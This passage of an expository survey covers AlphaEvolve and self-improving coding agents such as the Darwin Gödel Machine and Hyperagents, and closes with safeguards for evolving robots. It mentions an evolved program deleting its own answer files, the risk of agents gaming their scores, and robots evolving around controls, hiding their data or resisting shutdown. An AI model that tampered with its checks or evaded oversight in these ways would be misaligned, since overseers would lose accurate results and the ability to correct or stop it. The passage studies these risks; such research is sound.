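To start a run, a person writes an evaluator, a function that takes a program's output and returns one or more numbers to maximize. To search for a large network with a certain property, for example, the evaluator would run the program, check the network it builds, and return the network's size. The person also supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and puts a comment line before and after each part that AlphaEvolve may change. These markers limit what the language model can edit, but not what the edited program does when it runs. They would not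 have stopped the evolved program described in the previous section from deleting its own answer files.

AlphaEvolve's archive is a database of programs. The rule for managing it borrows from MAP-Elites and from "island" methods, in which several populations evolve mostly apart so that one early success cannot take over all of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as features that can keep the archive varied.

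For each new attempt, AlphaEvolve draws a parent and a few other programs from the database and builds a prompt from them. The prompt contains their code and scores, instructions for proposing changes, and anything the user adds, such as equations or research papers. The language model can also suggest instructions for future prompts. AlphaEvolve stores these in a second database, where they evolve alongside the programs.

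AlphaEvolve sends the prompt to one of two models. In the 2025 experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated many ideas quickly, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro generated fewer but better ones. The model usually outputs pairs of text blocks, in which the first block is text to find in the parent program and the second is its replacement. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements to produce a child program.

AlphaEvolve tests each child program in stages, starting with small, easy tests that catch broken programs. Only children that do well move on to harder tests. Because AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch did, it can spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single program. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. Promising children then enter the database with their scores and can become parents.

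### One program over two generations

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The parent program uses three residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut around them. It labels 86.2% of images correctly and has an average score of 0.624. The prompt also contains another program that scored 0.513. The language model generates a comment that the network could be larger, along with two edits. One increases the number of blocks from three to six, and the other replaces the training method, Adam, with AdamW, a variant that discourages large weights. AlphaEvolve applies both edits and sends the child program to the evaluator.

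The illustration stops before the child is scored. Suppose it scores 0.65 and enters the database, and AlphaEvolve later selects it as a parent. The new prompt includes the six-block program and its score, and the language model might suggest a lower learning rate. The grandchild would then inherit two improvements, the six blocks and AdamW, and test the lower learning rate. If the child had scored 0.4 instead, it would probably have had no offspring, and the three-block parent would still be available for another attempt.

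AlphaEvolve's programs evolve in Lewontin's sense, but the Gemini models that edit them do not. Although AlphaEvolve keeps a varied archive, each run has a fixed measure of success, which makes it closer to the bridge engineer's software than to POET.

### Results in mathematics

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

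Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block split the same way, for five rounds in total, since 4⁵ = 1,024. The new method then needs 48⁵ ≈ 255 million multiplications and Strassen's needs 49⁵ ≈ 282 million, a saving of about 10%. This count ignores additions and the time spent moving data, so a real computer would not necessarily finish 10% sooner.

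AlphaEvolve got there by evolving a program that searches for such methods. A method with *R* multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers, *T*, as a sum of *R* simple tables:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

where each *u*, *v* and *w* is a list of numbers and ⊗ multiplies every combination of their entries. The starting program adjusted the lists by a standard gradient method until the sum came close to *T*. In one lineage, 15 mutations added random noise to help the search explore, changed the optimizer, and introduced a penalty that pulled the entries toward whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the entries before checking the sum, so a successful method was exact. It scored each program by the smallest *R* it reached and by how often it got there from different random starts.

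The record holds only under narrow conditions. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a 47-multiplication method that works only in arithmetic with 0 and 1. Other methods need fewer than 49 multiplications but do not extend to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known multiplication counts for 14 matrix sizes but only matched the existing count of 23 for 3×3 matrices.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some improvements were very small. For example, it lowered a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one, and the previous record was 592. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which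 it made discoveries and advised on how to state them.

### Scheduling Google's data centers

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job even if half its processor is idle, so Google wanted a rule that leaves less capacity stranded in this way. AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in use and tested its changes in a simulator, using past records from Google's data centers. The winner fits on one line:

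score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. A machine with *c* = *m* = 0.2 scores −2.4, while one with *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1 scores −5.8.

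The new rule beat the old one on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not used, and Google deployed it in all its data centers. Measurements after the rollout confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing resources. Google preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning system partly because engineers can read the rule and predict its effects. A bad version could waste capacity but could not put a job on an unsuitable machine, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job.

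### Speeding up its own model's training

AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip, and this one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement. It scored each version by how fast the kernel ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave half to AlphaEvolve and kept the other half to test the result.

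The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the evolved rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken engineers several months.

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the model it runs on. Gemini proposed the edits, and later Gemini models train faster because of them, but people chose the kernel as the target and decided how to score the edits. The effect was small. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say they take months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve. If every further round saved another 1%, training time would halve after 69 rounds, which would take 17 years at one round every three months. A faster kernel also makes training cheaper without making the model more capable, although a company can spend the savings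 on more training.

Two other projects involved the software and hardware that run AI models. AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used calculation called FlashAttention by 32% in one configuration, starting from code that a compiler had already optimized. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit planned for a new TPU. Other design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the main benefit was finding it earlier.

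Novikov and colleagues suggest that the next Gemini could learn from what AlphaEvolve finds. This feedback would be more direct than the faster kernel, which speeds up Gemini's training, because it would change the resulting weights. ELM did something similar in 2022, when it trained its mutation model on that model's own successful edits.

### Which parts matter

The researchers removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see what each contributed, a procedure called ablation. They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, and averaged three runs of each version.

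Without evolution, the language model got the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes. This made results worse on both tasks, as did removing background on the problem from the prompt. On matrix multiplication, results also got significantly worse when the researchers stopped the prompts from evolving, let AlphaEvolve edit only one function instead of the whole file, or used a single small language model.

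The ablations suggest that an evolutionary loop works better than repeated requests to the same model, at least on two mathematical tasks. They are weaker evidence that diversity helps, because none compared the database with a simpler one that keeps only the best program. Earlier work on novelty search and MAP-Elites gives reasons to expect varied archives to help, but a language model can make larger changes to a program than a random mutation can, so it might depend less on a varied archive.

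### From research project to commercial service

Mathematicians soon used AlphaEvolve for more than finding record-breaking examples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that other researchers used it to prove new limits on how closely any efficient method can approximate solutions to certain problems, including a version of the traveling salesman problem. In some cases, AlphaEvolve has turned results for a few input values into a formula for all input values, according to a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. The abstract also describes combining AlphaEvolve with AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system.

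Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that the customer supplies the starting program and the evaluator. Google's service sends back changed programs, which the customer can run and score on any computer. Each customer therefore sets the selection criteria and chooses where the evolving programs run.

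The announcement includes results from more than a dozen customers. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines, so outside companies now use the loop to speed up AI training too. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% over a plan it had already optimized. A laboratory at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age with no prior knowledge of the literature, but the formula may well have been in Gemini's training data. Google selected these success stories for a product launch, so they don't show how often customers fail.

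Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also list newer results from Google itself. AlphaEvolve reduced unnecessary data writes in Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%. It also designed circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor with error rates ten times lower.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining the goals and scores for its automated runs. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did without it. Karl Sims had the same experience in 1994, when he saw what his speed score had left out after his creatures evolved into towers that fell over.

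### Open versions and later competitors

Programmers outside Google soon built their own versions. One is OpenEvolve, an open-source coding agent from 2025 that *CVEvolve* (2026) credits to Asankhaya Sharma. Another is ShinkaEvolve, which is also an open framework. Anyone who can pay for a language model and computing time can run such a system without Google's permission.

Open systems also let people without access to Google's models match some of AlphaEvolve's 2025 scores. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that uses islands and can run on models with public weights. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems, and beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9. The comparison with the two open systems is stronger because all three had the same budget, while for AlphaEvolve the researchers had only the published scores.

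Google DeepMind has since added formal proof to this kind of work. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for modeling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents use Gemini 4 and made some operations up to 290 times more efficient, with proofs of correctness in the proof checker Lean. A proof covers every possible input, while an ordinary evaluator tests only a sample. When AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention in 2025, it checked each edit on random inputs, and human experts then had to confirm that the final code was correct for all other inputs.

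## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it but doesn't change its own code, which Google's engineers wrote. In 2025, researchers also began using evolutionary loops to improve coding agents themselves. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement.

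Attempts to build programs that improve themselves predate language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that could generate, change and test its own rules of thumb. In practice, it depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. A system that improves itself without such help needs another way to tell good changes from bad ones.

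### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The user gives the machine a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is, such as the total reward expected over the machine's future. The starting software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and what people know about the environment. According to a later overview, *2006* (2007), a proof searcher works systematically through pairs of a proof and a program. When it finds a valid proof that using the program to rewrite the software would increase utility, the machine makes the change. The new code may remove the proof searcher itself.

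A search that accepts every small improvement can get stuck at a mediocre solution. The Gödel machine avoids this because it must prove that making a change now is better than continuing to search for another. Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites globally optimal, but this holds only for the chosen utility function and for what the axioms can prove, so the machine never makes a helpful change that it cannot prove to be helpful.

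That restriction rules out most changes to a modern AI agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on how the language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tries each change and measures the result on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks.

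Tests provide weaker evidence than proofs, and scores also vary between runs because a language model's output is partly random. Schmidhuber had already used evidence instead of proof in the 1990s, when his "success-story algorithm" undid self-modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. The DGM instead keeps older agents in an archive, so a mistake affects only one branch.

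### How the DGM edits itself

The DGM starts with a single coding agent, a folder of Python code built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays and edits files, but only whole files at a time. Each turn of the loop has five steps:

1. **Pick a parent.** The DGM draws an agent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
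2. **Diagnose its failures.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the best agents attempt another 140.
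5. **Add it to the archive.** The DGM keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The foundation model stays frozen, so the first and last agents use the same Claude model and differ only in their code. The rules for choosing parents and keeping children are fixed too. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite their own training code and produce new models, but they left this out because training a foundation model takes so much computation.

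The agent also relies on a separate model to diagnose its failures and decide what to improve. That model is given the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could in principle have prompted the agent to store the right answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might make. One descendant could view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text, whereas the first agent had to replace the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task, used a record of earlier attempts when making new ones, and had a language model choose the best result.

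The DGM's agents evolve in Lewontin's sense. Unlike in HADA, the agents that do the editing are themselves the population.

### Choosing a parent

An agent's chance of selection depends on its score α, between 0 and 1, and on its number *n* of working children:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), h = 1 / (1 + n),

p = s·h / (the sum of s·h over all eligible agents).

The first term, *s*, rises with the score and equals one half at a score of 0.5. The second, *h*, falls with each working child. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

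| Agent | Score α | Children n | s | h | s·h | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 13.0% |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.25 | 0.067 | 18.4% |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 68.6% |

Agent B scores twice as high as A. On scores alone, B would have a 33% chance of being selected as a parent and A would have 6%, but B's three children lower its chance to near A's. If C has a second child, C's chance falls to 59%, not yet counting the new child as a candidate, and the chances of A and B rise.

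A weak agent is therefore likely to become a parent eventually. If its chance stayed at 13%, agent A would have about a 75% chance of being chosen at least once in ten draws. This lets the DGM follow unpromising branches, as POET and novelty search do. Two of the ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents, like the damaged programs in Avida that led to EQU.

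### Results on two benchmarks

The main experiments used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and the agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The DGM tested its agents on up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages, including C++, Rust and Java. On Polyglot, agents used Claude to edit their own code and OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises.

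In 80 iterations, the DGM raised its best score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its best Polyglot agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, and 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks used during evolution, compared with 14.0%. The smaller set was no easier for the first agent, so part of the best agent's improvement on that set was probably specific to the tasks the DGM had used to select its agents.

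Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed or changed. These are the best scores on the task sets used during evolution:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

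The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the DGM improved by three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot, because one bad edit could hold back every later agent. Always choosing the best-scoring agent worked better, but still scored about ten points below the full DGM on SWE-bench. That version imitates the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as promoting its best agent to make the next edit.

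The second row shows results from a version used to test whether the agents benefit from editing themselves. The archive still grew, but the original agent made every change. SWE-bench scores rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the DGM's 30-point gain didn't require a better editor. The remaining 11 points are evidence for recursive self-improvement. The share of children that could still edit code is also evidence for it, at 51.3% for the full DGM and 32.5% when the original agent did the editing.

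A full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. Each version produced 80 children, but the DGM had more working ones to test. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. They did not test whether the cheaper versions would catch up if another $12,000 were spent on them.

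Most of the money went on testing. Evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 on Polyglot. The researchers ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got consistent results, with the best agents averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Do the improvements carry over?

An agent's code might contain tricks that work only with one language model. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents from the SWE-bench run with other models. With o3-mini, the first agent scored 23.0% and the best scored 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the scores were 19.0% and 59.5%, a larger gain than with the model used during evolution.

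The best agent from the Polyglot run transferred much less well. Its code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The paper presents these results as further evidence that the improvements generalize, but gains of just over one point are weak support. Most of this agent's benefit seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. This may be because SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, which makes general editing tools more useful.

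### Where SWE-bench stands now

In 2025, the DGM's 50.0% was comparable to the score of the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but below those of the best commercial systems. By February 2026 the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model they checked could also reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions from memory.

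OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

These problems affect the DGM's absolute scores more than its gains. The first and last agents used the same frozen Claude model, so both had access to anything it had memorized. Better tools may have helped Claude use what it had memorized, but memorization alone can't explain why the last agent scored 30 points higher than the first.

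### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gets better at improving itself only if the skill its benchmark measures is also the skill needed to edit its code. This is plausible when the benchmark tests programming, but an agent selected for writing good poems would not necessarily become better at rewriting software. The DGM's diagnosis step, which its agents cannot change, is also designed for coding.

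*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Each "hyperagent" is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can read the code and test results of every earlier agent in the archive. Its initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code, so it has to decide what to improve.

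Zhang and colleagues tested the system in four domains:

- **Coding.** Agents solve Polyglot tasks, under the same conditions as the DGM.
- **Paper review.** Agents read an AI research paper and predict whether a leading conference accepted it.
- **Robot rewards.** Agents write the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot.
- **Mathematics grading.** Agents grade solutions to Olympiad problems, and the evaluator compares their grades with those of human experts.

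The new system did about as well as the DGM on coding. Its median score across five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. It had no diagnosis step written for programming, so the result suggests that the meta agent can do the diagnosis itself.

The paper-review and robot experiments ran together, with 100 iterations in each of five runs. The scores below are medians on tasks the agents had not seen during evolution. For paper review, a score of 0.710 means the agent predicted 71% of the decisions correctly.

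| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full Hyperagents system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes all the edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the original DGM and the two versions with parts removed, but its lead over the DGM with rewritten instructions was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an editable meta agent can replace a person's work in adapting the DGM to a new domain, and weaker evidence that the agent does it better.

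The zeros for paper review make the progress look greater than it was. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that always answered "reject" in the right format would have scored much higher. The median also hides large differences between runs. For the version without an archive, the confidence interval extends from 0 to 0.560, so some runs evidently solved the format problem. Since the conferences' decisions are public, the language model may also have memorized some of them.

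The robot test was harder to pass by fixing a format. During evolution, agents wrote rewards that taught the robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would make it raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348, but a robot that crouches and then jumps gets higher. Height is a deceptive score, as in the maze experiments, because crouching lowers it at first. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while the DGM with rewritten instructions often produced robots that stood still.

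### What the meta agents learned

In several runs, the meta agents built tools for their own work. They wrote code to record scores over time and added a memory file where later agents could read earlier agents' conclusions. According to one of these files, generation 55 predicted 63% of paper decisions correctly but rejected too many good papers. By generation 66, the agent was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The notes attribute this to an overcorrection in generation 65 and list stricter criteria for the next attempt.

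Zhang and colleagues tested whether these habits help in a new domain. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them mathematics grading, which they had never seen. Each meta agent stayed fixed during the test and had 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The measure, called imp@50, is

imp@50 = (score of the best new task agent) − (score of the starting task agent).

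The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, as did meta agents from the DGM with rewritten instructions. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.630. The researchers transferred the two parts separately to find out which was responsible. The evolved meta agent alone scored 0.620, and the evolved task agent alone scored 0.100. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires.

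In a longer run of 200 iterations, with meta agents that could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not significant. Earlier experience helped the system get started sooner, but there is little evidence that it improved final performance.

The system also improved ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading program made by people, raising its accuracy on the full set of solutions from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognizing partly correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader often marked as completely right or completely wrong.

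### What stays fixed

Hyperagents can change more of themselves than the DGM's agents can, but several parts remain out of reach:

| Part | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for the task | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed, except in one trial |
| Evaluator and tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
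| Foundation model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator and parent selection fixed partly for safety, for example to stop agents from gaming their scores, and partly to compare runs.

In a preliminary trial, they did let agents change the parent-selection rule. The rule started as a random draw, and the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced the random draw with versions of a well-known method called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for neglected options:

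score + c·√(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)).

Here *n* is the agent's number of children, *N* is the total number of children, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. For the three agents in the earlier example, with *c* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.95 for C, 0.83 for A and 0.72 for B. It ranks the childless agent A above B, while the DGM's rule puts B slightly ahead.

Later versions of the rule added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, or explored more widely when progress slowed. The average score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial shows that agents can take over some of the control over reproduction that humans have in the breeder scenario, but not that they do it better than people.

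Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress leveled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. The system might therefore be only finitely open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, as they expect POET to be. Evolved agents may also call the language model more often in each iteration, so the number of iterations can understate the growth in computation.

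### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

Other researchers kept the DGM's basic design and tried to make better use of its archive. The DGM chooses parents mainly by their own scores, but an agent that solves many tasks may still make poor edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia that includes Schmidhuber, scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* mentions a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true long-term value of every clade could act as the original Gödel machine would, without having to search for proofs.

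A real system can only estimate that value from test results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out how the Huxley-Gödel Machine does this. For each agent, it adds up the successes *S* and failures *F* of the whole clade. It then draws a random number from a probability distribution with mean

(1 + S) / (2 + S + F),

and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. Clades with few results have a wider spread, so they sometimes win despite a lower average.

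Suppose agent X solved 5 of 10 tasks and has no children. Agent Y solved 4 of 10, but its two children together solved 14 of 20. The mean is 6/12 = 0.50 for X and 19/32 ≈ 0.59 for Y, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose Y. The DGM's formula would make X more than five times as likely to be chosen as Y, because X has the higher score and no children.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates its tests differently from the DGM, which gives each working child a whole batch of tasks before moving on. The newer system decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates one when the number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.5, the 11th agent is created after 100 tests and the 12th after 121. Promising agents get more of the tests, and less money is spent on weak ones.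 Its creators describe the result as human-level development of coding agents.

### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing experience between branches

In the DGM, an agent learns only from its own line of ancestors. If one branch invents a better editing tool, another branch has to invent it again. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group-Evolving Agents* that this biological restriction doesn't have to apply to software. Their system picks two parents at a time and gives both the pair's combined records, including past code changes, failed solutions and test results. Each parent then produces one child.

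The parents must score well and also differ from other agents. The system lists which of a set of sample tasks each agent solved and compares the lists. If one agent solved tasks 1, 2 and 3 and another solved 3, 4 and 5, they share one success out of three, and the distance between them is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbors, much as in novelty search. The system ranks agents by

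score × √novelty.

An agent with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.36 gets 0.24, so it ranks ahead of an agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16, which gets 0.20.

Weng and colleagues compared Group-Evolving Agents with their own version of the DGM. The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the DGM version scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Both methods created the same number of agents and used the same models, so the gaps are good evidence that sharing experience helps. When the researchers introduced bugs into the agents' code, the group method repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for the DGM version.

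These scores are not directly comparable to the DGM's 50.0% from 2025 because Weng and colleagues used newer Claude models. They also switched from the smaller Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 partway through each run, so the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench reflects both better agent code and a better model.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing before editing

The Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) takes its rules for choosing parents from the Huxley-Gödel Machine and changes how an agent decides what to edit. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed task. That failure might reveal a general weakness, or it might be an accident of the task. Liu and colleagues use three kinds of edit:

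- **Clonal mutation** is the older method, in which the agent studies one of its failures.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** compares the agent's behavior on at least two tasks and looks for a recurring problem.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** compares the agent with one from another branch that attempted the same task. The agent does not copy the other's code. It tries to work out what the other did differently and build that into its own program.

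Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which an agent has many components, some faulty, and solves a task only if all the components needed for that task work. Suppose a failed task needs four components and one is faulty. An agent that picks one to repair has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the faulty one. If a second failed task shares two of those components, including the faulty one, the chance rises to 1 in 2. In simulations based on this model, the Mendel Gödel Machine improved faster than the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine whenever comparisons made a successful repair more likely. The model assumes that the comparison points to the right cause, but two tasks can fail for unrelated reasons, and comparing them may then lead the agent to repair a component that works.

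The comparisons need no extra tests because the archive already contains the records. To make more comparisons possible, the system prioritizes testing agents on tasks that another agent has failed.

The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Liu and colleagues note that the final score is higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which they estimate is about 117 times as large as the Qwen model. The evolved agent scored 96.9% when they switched its model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without further evolution. Polyglot's exercises are public, so some may have been in newer models' training data. But the Qwen run started and ended with the same model, so its gain of 42.5 points came from changes to the code around the model.

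## Safeguards in these projects and how well they have held

### An earlier plan for evolving robots

Researchers who evolve physical robots were thinking about control before coding agents began to rewrite themselves. In their work, software creates a robot's digital specification by mutating one parent's specification or mixing two, and 3D printers and robot arms build the offspring. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) expected robots that reproduce and evolve with little human help to arrive within a decade. They worried that the robots might multiply until they exhausted local resources. They also worried that selection for a task might favor harmful shortcuts, such as cutting up car tires for the rubber, or that robots might become so much better than people at making decisions that they ended up running people's lives.

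Eiben and colleagues' main proposal was to make it impossible for robots to reproduce outside a central facility. Its operators could count the robots, limit how many it builds per day, test each one before release, and halt evolution by shutting the facility down. They could reject a dangerous design even before building it, since each robot's specification exists before the robot does. The researchers also suggested using computer models to predict where evolution was heading, and giving the robots built-in values, such as having no wish to reproduce independently.

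They did not expect these controls to work forever, because evolving robots could adapt to them. They thought it very unlikely that robots would learn to reproduce elsewhere, but suggested controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. They thought it more likely that robots would stop sharing their data, so they proposed a compulsory recorder like the ones in aircraft. Built-in values could mutate, so operators would need to recheck them in every new robot. Operators might also grow fond of robots with big eyes or sweet sounds and hesitate to switch them off, which would give those features an evolutionary advantage.

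The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) resembles this facility in some ways. A fixed program chooses which agents reproduce, the run stops after 80 iterations, and the archive records each agent's parent. But anyone with a copy of the DGM's files can start another run, whereas robots need bodies, so whoever controls the printers controls their reproduction. Eiben and colleagues also wanted a safety test before release, while the DGM adds a child to its archive if the child runs and can still edit code.

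### What the projects document

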